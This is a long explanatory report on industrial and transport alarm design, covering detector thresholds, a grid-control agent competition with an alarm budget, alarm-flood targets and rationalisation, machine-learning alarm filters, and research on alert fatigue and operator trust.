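After the accident, the six biggest railways agreed to stop trains when a detector reads 170°F above the air temperature, and to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune judged that neither measure seemed likely to have changed the outcome. The Salem reading was 67°F below that threshold, and an average spacing of 15 miles still allows a gap of 19 miles. The NTSB called for more research and for rules on detectors, because there were no federal standards for where to put them or when they should trigger an alarm.

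In May 2026 a House committee approved a transport bill that includes better trackside defect detection, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The Association of American Railroads objects that parts of the package would raise costs with no proven safety benefit. A fair test of a lower threshold would count both the failing bearings it caught and the trains it stopped needlessly. The railways are best placed to publish both figures because they run the detectors.

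### A grid-control agent with a budget for alarms

At East Palestine, fixed limits determined whether the system alerted a person. In a 2021 competition, the software made that decision itself, with a limit on how often it could raise an alarm. The competition was part of "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series in which teams write software agents that operate a simulated electricity grid. Many of the agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes this edition, in which agents could also send alarms to an imaginary human operator.

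An agent had to keep the grid running through 24 simulated weeks, in steps of five minutes, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Each alarm specified one of three areas of the grid and used one unit of a budget that represented the operator's attention. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day and held at most three. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours for each new one.

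If the agent got through the week without a blackout, it received the full 100 points for its alarms. If the grid failed, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. The organisers considered anything later useless, because an operator would have no time to study the problem, and anything earlier too unselective. The best moment was 35 minutes ahead. With L as the lead time in minutes,

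alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − L| / 25) × A

where A is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

About 100 people took part. The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks and had blackouts in the other eight. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its blackouts and the runner-up before four. Their alarm scores were 52 and 31, and the fifth-placed agent's was below zero. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the winner's alarm module raised an alarm when the agent could not clear an overload. The agent first searched up to four actions ahead, so it did not raise an alarm for every overload it could fix. The runner-up combined rules with a trained network that estimated whether an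 alarm was appropriate, but it still reacted quickly to overloads. It spent 10% of the time with too little budget to send an alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

Marot and colleagues do not report precision, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The winning agent sent 0.63 alarms a day and kept the grid running for a total of about 132 simulated days, so it sent about 83 alarms and correctly predicted five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have warned of real danger from which the agent then rescued the grid. Even so, an operator would have had to answer many alarms for each blackout. The scoring did little to discourage this, because an agent that avoided a blackout got full marks however many alarms it had sent.

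Some of the valid alarms were also partly due to luck. In two of the weeks, both agents had used up their alarm budgets shortly before the blackout and would probably have sent another alarm if they had been able to. Most of the missed blackouts happened soon after a high-voltage line was lost, and the agent sent its alarm ten minutes or less before the blackout. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents could not yet be considered trustworthy enough.

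The researchers also tested two other agents with a simple rule that sends an alarm if one line is out and another is overloaded. For an agent that took no action, the rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios. For an expert agent that tried to solve the problems, it succeeded in only 10. When the researchers added a simulation of possible line losses, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The rule could detect the obvious problems that made the passive agent fail. The expert agent solved those problems and failed in more complicated ways, so the rule wasted its alarms on overloads that the agent could handle. A utility that improves its control software should therefore expect to set its warnings again.

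No human operators took part in the competition. The budget is based on the number of alarms and refills at the same rate at noon and at four in the morning, and nobody tested whether 35 minutes is long enough to understand the problem and take over. The idea of a budget is still useful because it raises the penalty for each alarm when operators have little attention to spare. This means a higher F in the cost formula and therefore a higher threshold.

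These agents had no estimate of whether the operator would do better. Research on "learning to defer" adds one. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) describes how to train a model on past cases and the expert's own decisions, so that it learns which cases to pass on. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied a related method to past breast-screening records from the United Kingdom. Compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Those records contained thousands of cases with both the clinicians' judgements and the eventual diagnosis. A grid company has few blackouts to learn from and seldom knows what its operators would have done in the cases the software handled, so it would have to collect much of that evidence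 in a simulator.

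## Keeping the total number of alarms within what one operator can handle

A threshold limits the warnings from one model, but an operator receives alarms from every pump, valve and instrument she watches. Even if each alarm is sensible by itself, there may be too many for her to read. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them, commonly defined as more than ten in ten minutes.

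The best-known alarm flood came before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning had started a fire that morning and disturbed the plant. Hours later, liquid was still flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The explosion that followed injured 26 people. According to the investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. The investigators criticised the number of alarms and their poor prioritisation, but also displays that did not help the operators understand the process and too little training for a long upset, so reducing the number of alarms would have solved only part of the problem.

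### The rate targets and where they come from

Three documents guide most work on alarms. The first is the American standard, ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Its second edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA has begun work on a third. Sellers disagree about the status of the 2016 text, and the American National Standards Institute's shop has marked it as historical, so a company that must comply should ask ISA which edition applies. The second document is the international standard, IEC 62682, which grew out of the American one. Its second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The third is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Its first edition, in 1999, contained the first widely used targets, and its fourth is EEMUA's *Alarm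 Systems* (2024).

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (Institution of Chemical Engineers Safety Centre, 2021) collects the main alarm targets for one operator's console. It predates the latest IEC and EEMUA editions, so a company should check the figures against those.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | More than 20 |
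| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | Under 5 (IEC, ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

These numbers come from large process plants such as refineries, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries and smaller plants to adjust them. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, writes that they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. VanCamp markets alarm software for the supplier Emerson and votes on the ISA committee, so this admission carries some weight.

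The average of one alarm in ten minutes allows the operator time to assess the situation, act and see the process respond. The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes assumes a much quicker response. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, cite an earlier study in which Reising and two colleagues analysed videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator. They estimated that an operator needed about 49 seconds per alarm. Older workload research suggests keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time available, which gives

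49 / 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm

or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. The researchers made this calculation after EEMUA had published its limit, so it supports the number but did not produce it. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken each of the two operators almost two hours.

An experiment with students also suggested a limit above ten alarms per ten minutes. According to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, the students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten, but clearly worse at 20. David Strobhar, whose consortium ran the test, thought this contradicted EEMUA's view that ten alarms per ten minutes is very likely to be unacceptable. But EEMUA is describing a long-term average, and a rate that a student can manage in a test may leave an operator no time for the telephone, the log or the rest of the plant.

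The time an operator needs to handle an alarm also depends on the problem. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, compares two alarms. When a pump stops, the operator restarts it or switches to the spare. When the level is high in a tank with three inlets and three outlets, she has to compare six flows with their expected values before she knows which one to change. She might handle several pump alarms in ten minutes but only a few tank alarms in an hour. A company should time its own operators in a simulator before it adopts the limit of ten.

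### A good average with two floods in it

Suppose an operator receives 60 alarms in a 12-hour shift. The shift contains 72 ten-minute periods, so the average is 0.83 alarms per period, which meets the target. At 49 seconds each, the alarms take 49 minutes of the shift.

A compressor trips at three in the morning. Nineteen alarms arrive in one ten-minute period and 14 in the next, and the other 27 are spread over the shift's remaining 70 periods. The two alarm floods make up 2.8% of the periods, against a target below 1%. Their 33 alarms take 27 minutes to handle, but the operator has only 20 minutes, during the part of the shift when a missed alarm is most likely to matter.

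Hollifield describes a more extreme case, a week that averaged 0.96 alarms per ten minutes but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If an operator can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, the two floods contained 182 more alarms than she could handle, even though most plant managers would be pleased with the weekly average.

The percentage of time in flood can also be low in a month that includes a severe flood. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so a console can meet the 1% target with up to 43 periods, or about seven hours, in flood. The last 11 minutes at Milford Haven would have filled two or three periods, well under 0.1% of the month. A manager therefore also needs to see the highest count in any ten minutes. A moving window is best for this count, because a burst of 18 alarms can be split across two fixed periods, with nine in each.

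### From the written policy to a shorter alarm list

The procedure starts with a written policy called an alarm philosophy, which ISA-18.2 requires. It defines what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities, who may change a limit or hide an alarm, and which targets apply. Without it, engineers working years apart give similar alarms different names and priorities. Modern control systems also let engineers add an alarm by ticking a box.

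A team that includes operators then reviews every alarm, a process called rationalisation. The team asks what the operator should do when the alarm sounds, what will happen if she doesn't do it, and how long she has. If she has nothing to do, the message belongs in a log. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, a guide for the offshore industry, adds two questions, whether the alarm's message is clear and whether the alarm duplicates another one. For example, a pump that stops may set off alarms for the stoppage, low flow and low pressure, when one alarm would be enough.

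An alarm limit should leave the operator enough time to respond. Suppose the water in a waterworks tank rises by 2 cm a minute and overflows at 4.00 metres. The operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm and five to find the cause, and a valve then takes six minutes to have an effect, which makes 13 minutes in total. In that time the water rises 26 cm, so an alarm at 3.80 metres comes too late. An alarm at 3.70 metres gives her 15 minutes. If the water could rise too fast for any useful limit to give her enough time, the company would need an automatic cut-off instead of an alarm.

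An alarm's priority depends on how severe the consequence would be and how much time is left to prevent it. VanCamp recommends considering only the direct consequence of not responding. If a team assumes that the operator doesn't respond, then the protective system fails, and then someone makes another mistake, it can justify a high priority for almost any alarm. If half the alarms are high priority, the operator can no longer use priority to decide which to handle first.

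Some alarms are useful in principle but badly set. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly, often three or more times a minute, because the measurement is hovering at the limit. Engineers can add a deadband, so that the tank alarm starts at 3.70 metres but clears only below 3.65, or a delay, so that it sounds only if the level stays high for, say, ten seconds. However, a delay leaves the operator less time to respond, and too wide a deadband keeps the alarm on after the problem has gone. Fixing chattering alarms can greatly reduce the total number of alarms. Across 15 improvement projects at power plants, Hollifield's firm found that they accounted for 52% of all alarm occurrences.

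A stale alarm is one that stays on the list for a day or more. It may come from idle equipment or a fault awaiting repair. VanCamp considers the alarm list the wrong place to track outstanding repairs, because the operator has already done what she can. The fault should move to a work order, and the company has to decide whether anyone still needs a warning if the fault gets worse.

Many alarms are meaningful only in certain plant states. Low flow through a pump is a problem when the pump is running but normal when someone has just switched it off. Suppression by plant state automatically hides the alarm in the second case. It is the main remedy for alarm floods after a trip, when dozens of machines stop as designed and each sets off a low-flow or low-pressure alarm. Suppression depends on the software having the correct state, however, and at Milford Haven the control system showed a closed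 valve as open. A rule that hides alarms should therefore check more than one signal, such as the pump's electric current as well as its switch. EEMUA includes a worked hazard study for suppression, a sensible precedent for treating every such rule as a change to a safety system.

Shelving means suppressing an alarm by hand for a fixed time, after which it returns automatically. An operator might do this when a faulty sensor keeps interrupting her. According to the consulting firm exida, both standards now require control systems to offer shelving. The company should have the system record who shelved each alarm, why and until when, and should give the list to each incoming operator. Shelving improves the plant's alarm statistics without fixing anything, so the monthly report should count shelved alarms alongside visible ones.

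Monitoring shows whether these measures have worked. An audit compares the settings in the control system with the approved ones, since individual changes soon undo a review. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests a simple test before any change, which is to work out how many of last month's alarms would have sounded under the proposed settings. For suppression, the team should also check whether the operator needed any of the alarms that would have disappeared.

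A company with little money can start by repairing its ten worst alarms each month instead of doing the full review first. This is quick, and Reising and Montgomery recommend it as the best single step for a site with limited resources. A few alarms usually cause most of the load. In one of Hollifield's examples, ten alarms produced 76% of all occurrences, and the top two produced about 48,000 in 30 days.

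### What 37 consoles achieved

Reising and Montgomery, funded by a consortium of companies in the industry, tested whether real plants could meet the EEMUA targets. They collected one to three months of alarm records from each of 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about five in an earlier survey by the Health and Safety Executive. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one, and another quarter had between one and two.

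Alarm floods were much harder to avoid. Only two consoles came close to staying within the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, and neither exceeded 20. The other 35 all had ten-minute periods with more than 30 alarms, and 24 of them had at least one with more than 100. The researchers did not record when upsets happened, so the two best consoles may simply have had no serious upset in those months.

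The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because companies had data more readily available for their better consoles. The study is also more than 20 years old, so it cannot show how common alarm floods are now. But it does show that a plant with an acceptable average alarm rate can still flood its operators with alarms when something goes wrong.

The researchers also found that consoles with fewer alarms tended to have more complete alarm rationalisation, more sophisticated automatic control and more frequent attention to the worst alarms. Consoles where staff checked the average alarm rate more often had higher rates, perhaps because companies monitor troublesome consoles more closely. The researchers concluded that measuring alarm rates is not enough to reduce them. Their statistical model explained only about half the variation, and a correlation cannot show which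 practices caused the improvement.

Before-and-after accounts from individual sites give a better idea of the order of work. One site still had high alarm rates after ten years of reviewing its alarms. When it began to track and fix the worst alarms routinely, its average rate fell by about 75% in six months, but it still had floods after major upsets. Another site's review added nearly 20% more configured alarms, yet the number that sounded fell by a third. After more than two years of monthly work on the worst alarms, its alarm load was about 6% of the original. Hollifield says that a review usually removes 50% to 75% of configured alarms, but this site's results suggest that a company should judge the work by how many alarms its operators receive. The sites volunteered these accounts as success stories, and nobody collected accounts of failed efforts.

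### Whether operators do better with fewer alarms

Reducing the number of alarms is only useful if operators then handle upsets better. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2022) tested this with 11 qualified operators in a realistic simulator. It compared the original alarm system, a rationalised one, and one that adapted to the state of the plant. The operators used each system with and without automation that took over much of the shutdown.

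The researchers describe the tasks in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021), which covers only the original and the state-based alarms. A refrigeration compressor at an ethylene plant tripped, and the operator had to isolate part of the plant. One valve stayed open although the display showed it as closed, and the operator had to discover this while dealing with the trip. The original alarm system produced about 250 alarms and the state-based one about five. The operator made about 120 control moves without automation and about eight with it.

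Operators rated their workload lower with five alarms than with 250, and lower with the automation than without it. The automation also reduced flaring, the burning of excess gas, which the researchers used as their measure of performance. The alarm system made little difference to flaring, according to *Chemical Processing*, but the journal abstract reports that both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. The two accounts may differ partly because the journal article's statistical test covers workload and flaring together, and such a test can give a significant result when mainly one of them changes.

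The flaring total covered the period from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve. The totals were similar, so they give little evidence that the shorter list helped operators find the valve sooner, although the researchers report faster responses when they describe the improvements as a whole. The operators knew beforehand that a valve would fail. An operator who doesn't know might benefit more from a short list, or might trust the display and never look for a fault.

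*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) reports an older experiment with nuclear crews, funded by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display* explains that the researchers varied how much the software reduced the number of alarms, and whether it suppressed the less important ones or gave them a lower priority. They also compared three displays: fixed tiles, tiles with a message list, and alarms built into the process diagrams. Six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 simulated trials.

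None of the six crews performed deficiently with any of the designs, though the operators pointed out strengths and weaknesses in each. This is reassuring about the designs tested, but six crews are too few to show that the designs were equally good, and trained pairs of operators can make up for a poor display. Brown, O'Hara and Higgins (2000) used the NRC's alarm research to revise the agency's guidance for reviewing alarm systems.

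The strongest reasons for cutting alarms are therefore that it reduces workload and that one operator has time to handle only so many. The ethylene experiment supports automating routine moves more than it supports cutting alarms as a way to improve control of the plant, though automation gives operators less practice.

### Where an early warning should appear

An early warning rarely meets the criteria for an alarm, because the operator may have days to respond, the right action may be unclear, and most warnings may be false. In *Alarm Management*, Briwa, Leva and colleagues distinguish alarms, which need immediate intervention, from alerts, which need attention when possible, and prompts, which are requests for the operator to confirm or do something. EEMUA also treats alerts, prompts and events separately from alarms. By these definitions, most early warnings are alerts.

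| Place | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm list | The operator sees it at once, day and night | False warnings mix with alarms that need action |
| Separate queue on the operator's screen | She can read it between other tasks and keeps up with the plant | It may wait unread during a busy shift |
| Maintenance desk | Staff have repair histories and time to investigate | The desk may be empty at night, and the operator may not hear of the problem |

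Low precision is a better reason to keep early warnings off the alarm list than volume, which is rarely enough reason by itself. In the earlier thousand-pump example, the model gave 3.4 warnings a day at its middle threshold, while a console at the target rate receives about 144 alarms a day. But the model's precision was only 12%, and an operator who sees these warnings among the alarms may start to doubt the real alarms too.

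A separate desk needs someone with a duty to act on its warnings. Norfolk Southern had a separate desk on the night of the East Palestine derailment, but no one called the crew in response to its alert. Whoever receives a warning must have a deadline for answering it, and the system should pass the warning to someone else if they miss the deadline.

The time left before the operator would have to act is the most useful basis for deciding where to send a warning. Suppose a pump bearing is at 79 °C and its alarm limit is 95 °C. If the bearing is warming by 1 °C a day, about 16 days remain, so the warning can go to the maintenance desk, with a copy in the operator's queue. If it is warming by 8 °C an hour, only two hours remain, so the warning belongs on the alarm list, with an instruction such as switching to the standby pump. The company can apply the same rule to every model, sending the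 warning directly to the operator if the maintenance desk cannot respond in time.

### AI that groups, ranks or hides alarms

Engineers write suppression rules by hand, which takes a long time for a plant with thousands of alarms. Learning methods try to find the patterns in past records. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* reviews several of them. One group looks for alarms that often occur together, so that the screen can show them as a single entry. Some methods use transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one signal helps predict another and so suggests which came first in a chain of events. In one three-day alarm flood, this analysis indicated that alarms on two main measurements would have been enough. On helicopter flights, a method based on the possible combinations of component failures cut alarms by 80%.

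Ranking leaves every alarm available but puts the most urgent first. The student experiment offers some support for ranking, since grouping the list by priority improved performance by about 40% when 20 alarms arrived in ten minutes. People had set those priorities in advance. A learned ranking can also use the current state of the plant, but training it requires examples of which alarms mattered in past upsets, and plants have few of those.

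Models can also learn state-based suppression. According to the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5* (2019), a reactor trip in an old nuclear control room might set off 20 to 30 alarms spread over 12 boards. A new digital system would show between 150 and 200 alarm points on one screen, most of them normal consequences of the trip. The researchers trained models to recognise the alarms that belong to a given plant state, so that an unexpected one would stand out. They regarded the work as a proof of concept.

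*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* tested software that made an alarm quieter and less conspicuous if the operator's gaze suggested that she already expected it. In a trial with 24 engineering students, the software did not significantly improve their control of the process. Looking at a value is also weak evidence of understanding it, so the software could quieten an alarm for an operator who has not noticed the problem.

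The main danger of all these methods is hiding an alarm the operator needs. In most past records, low flow follows a pump trip and adds no information. If a pipe breaks just as the pump trips, the low flow has a second cause, but the software will still treat it as a consequence of the trip. Operators most need help with rare combinations of faults like this, which are also the least common in the records a learning method is trained on.

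An invented example shows how to weigh the risk. Suppose 200 alarms arrive in ten minutes and four of them matter. A filter hides 95% of the unimportant alarms but also hides each important one with a probability of 5%. The operator now sees about 14 alarms. The chance that at least one important alarm is missing is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

if the errors are independent. That sounds bad, but without the filter she could deal with only about ten of the 200. On a quiet day with ten alarms she would have read them all, and the filter could only take away something she needed. A company that uses such a filter should therefore activate it only during floods, and move the hidden alarms to a second list that the operator can open at any time. It should also name the alarms that the filter may never hide, beginning with those that protect people.

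Testing the filter takes more data than most plants have. If it hides none of 60 important alarms in a test, the true share it hides could still be as high as about 5%, the rate in the example. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the company would need to test the filter on about 300 important alarms and find none hidden. Few plants have had that many in real alarm floods, so engineers would have to create most of them in a simulator, including faults in which a valve or sensor gives the wrong state.

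## Recognising alert fatigue and its causes

Operators can stop responding to warnings even when they receive very few. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied an alert in West African airspace meant to warn controllers that two aircraft are dangerously close. It went off 315 times in 11 months, or about once a day, and 313 of the alerts were false. In most cases the software had mistaken two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft. Seven of the 26 controllers surveyed said they suppressed the alerts. One alert a day can hardly have overloaded them, but they had learned that it was almost always wrong.

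### Three causes and their signs in the log

Alert fatigue can have at least three causes. One is overload, when more warnings arrive than the operator has time to answer. She is willing to answer them, so the remedy is to cut the alarm load or give her help.

Another cause of alert fatigue is learned distrust, often called the cry-wolf effect. The operator has time to respond to a warning but has found that its source is usually wrong. Extra staff won't help, because a second operator would soon learn the same thing. The company has to make the warnings more precise or show enough evidence with each one for the operator to check it quickly.

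The third is habituation. People notice a signal less when it keeps repeating without consequence, even if they have no reason to doubt it. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but less when the warning's appearance changed. Changing the appearance of alarms would be risky in a control room, where operators judge an alarm's priority by its colour and sound. It is safer to stop needless repeats and show what has changed in each new message, such as "4 °C warmer than yesterday".

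A company can use its alarm log to help tell these causes apart. The patterns below follow from how each cause works, and no study has validated them as a diagnostic test.

| In the log | Overload | Learned distrust | Dulled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Falls for all sources in busy periods, then recovers | Low for one source, even in quiet periods | Falls as the same warning repeats |
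| Time to acknowledge | Long during bursts | Long, or too short to have read the message | Grows gradually, or becomes a quick habit |
| Acknowledgement without action | Many alarms acknowledged together | Common for one source | Common for repeats, rare for new messages |
| Shelving | Many alarms during an upset | The same source, shift after shift | Little change |
| Muting | All sounds during an upset | One source's sound, if the system allows it | The usual sound, as a matter of routine |

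Suppose a waterworks compares how often its operators acted on a warning within 15 minutes (the figures are invented).

| | January, quiet hours | January, busy hours | June, quiet hours | June, busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-limit alarms | 96% | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| Early warnings from the pump model | 93% | 78% | 61% | 47% |

Overload probably explains the gap of about 15 points between quiet and busy hours. It doesn't explain why the response to the pump model's warnings fell by about 30 points between January and June, because operators kept answering the other alarms and the response fell in quiet hours too. The company could separate each pump's first warning from later ones. If operators acted on about 60% of both, they probably distrust the model. If they acted on 85% of first warnings but 40% of repeats, dulled attention is more likely, unless they had good reason not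 to inspect the same pump twice. The company should also compare day and night shifts, because tired operators may respond more slowly to everything.

An acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed a button. To show whether the operator acted on the warning, the log must also record whether she opened the trend, called someone or requested an inspection. A missing response is just as ambiguous, because the operator may have dealt with the problem before the warning or correctly judged the warning to be false. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that American controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of those alerts were very brief.

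The most useful measure is therefore how operators respond to warnings that later prove true. The invented pump model produces only about 12 such warnings a month at its middle threshold, so a company needs several months of records.

### Compliance and reliance

Operators respond to the absence of warnings as well as to warnings. The researcher Joachim Meyer used "compliance" to mean acting on a warning and "reliance" to mean taking no action when there is no warning. With the pump model, an operator complies by checking the bearing when a warning appears, and relies on the model by not looking at the bearing temperatures the rest of the time.

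In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed faults should reduce reliance. Neither compliance nor reliance is good or bad in itself. An operator who complies without checking will shut down healthy pumps, and one who relies completely on the model will overlook the faults it misses. The alarm log shows compliance, but a company also needs to know how often operators open the trends when no warning is active to measure reliance.

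### How people respond to unreliable alarms

James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, varying the share that were true. Most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so they answered about a quarter when a quarter were true. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), just under 10% followed an all-or-nothing strategy, ignoring every alarm when 25% were true and answering every alarm when 75% were.

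Matching is a poor strategy when a missed fault is expensive. At the middle threshold, 12% of the invented pump model's warnings are true, and it warns of about 147 faults a year. An operator who matched that rate by checking a random 12% of the warnings would find about 18 of those faults. She would save about $22,000 by skipping about 1,090 checks at $20 each, but miss the other 129 faults, at a cost of $258,000. The cost formula used to set the threshold assumes that she checks every warning. If she doesn't, a different threshold may cost less.

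Operators do not have to choose at random if they can look at the evidence. Schuler describes four experiments in which Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2014) tested this with a simulated chemical plant. The alarms' precision ranged from 10% to 90%, and participants had a second task to do. When participants could not check the alarms, many ignored those with low precision. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when the second task became more demanding.

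A company that improves precision but leaves operators no time to check may therefore still see them ignore warnings. Schuler also combined results from earlier experiments in which people did two tasks at once. As precision rose, people followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer of them. With a very precise model, a company should expect operators to ignore fewer warnings but follow more of them without checking.

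### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) compared the two kinds of error directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the reading left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that gave spoken alerts, and two of those aids were right in only 60% of trials.

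| Aid | Alerts | True alerts | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 40 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| False alarms, no misses | 72 | 40 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Misses, no false alarms | 8 | 8 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The last column shows how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, measured in typical errors, like the gap of 3.6 between healthy and faulty pumps in the earlier example. Students whose aid gave false alarms performed worse than those with no aid. Even when the alert was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed failures but gave no false alarms. The students who had received false alarms seem to have double-checked the gauge before answering.

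The false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet between alerts they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and lose trust in the whole system. The number of alerts may also have distracted the students, who heard 72, while those with the perfect aid heard only eight.

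Each group had only eight students, and the researchers dropped one of them from the analysis. The students also knew in advance which kind of error to expect. Half a second is unimportant when a pump will fail in two weeks, so the finding that matters for a utility is that false alarms can make people use an aid less well, even when it catches every fault.

However, another experiment found an advantage in having more false alarms than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots follow a target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. Schuler reports that the pilots did better when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equal. These experiments therefore don't show that a company should always prefer misses. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error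 and on how quickly operators can check a warning.

### The 70% threshold

A widely repeated rule, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, holds that a warning aid should be right at least 70% of the time. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, the synthesis collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison from −2 to +2 according to whether the aid made performance significantly worse or better, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). Below that point, people were more likely to do better without the aid.

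Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They kept nine of the studies, added three, and measured how large each effect was instead of whether it was significant. The effect size d is the difference between performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. From 34 comparisons they obtained

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which is zero at a reliability of about 0.65. That is close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one of them was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, the line would have had no crossing point to estimate.

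The rule is also easy to misapply, because reliability here means the share of all cases, including healthy ones, that the aid judges correctly. This differs from precision, which is the share of warnings that are true. At its low threshold, the invented pump model is right about 99% of the time, although only 4.3% of its warnings are true. A model that never gave a warning would be right 99.95% of the time but detect no faults. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65% mark when they counted a large set of correctly ignored aircraft pairs and fell below it when they counted none.

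Researchers found no reliable link between precision and performance. In one of their studies, students searching a display benefited greatly from an aid whose alerts were true only 23% of the time, but searching was their only task. A company should therefore not use 70% precision as a cutoff for choosing a system. It should ask for the precision at its own base rate, then find out whether its operators have time to check the warnings.

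### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

If false alarms always led people to ignore true ones, the effect should be visible in American air traffic control, where nuisance alerts are common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances in the centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in those that handle arrivals and departures. In the centres that handle aircraft between airports, they estimated that 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were nuisances.

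Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation (came closer than the rules allow). Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation, so there seemed to be no cry-wolf effect.

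One reason may be that the controllers were already watching the aircraft and expected the conflict, so they often acted before the alert, which was a backup to their own judgement. They could also check the alert against the radar screen, much as Manzey's participants could check an alarm. About half the alerts were true, a far higher share than in the pump example or in West Africa. Controllers are also trained professionals responsible for real aircraft, while a student in a laboratory loses little by ignoring an alarm.

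The study can't show which of these reasons mattered most. It also doesn't prove that false alerts are harmless. Five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and comparing them would not reveal a loss of trust common to all five. Radar tracks show only responses that moved an aircraft, so a controller who examined an alert and correctly decided to do nothing would look the same as one who ignored it.

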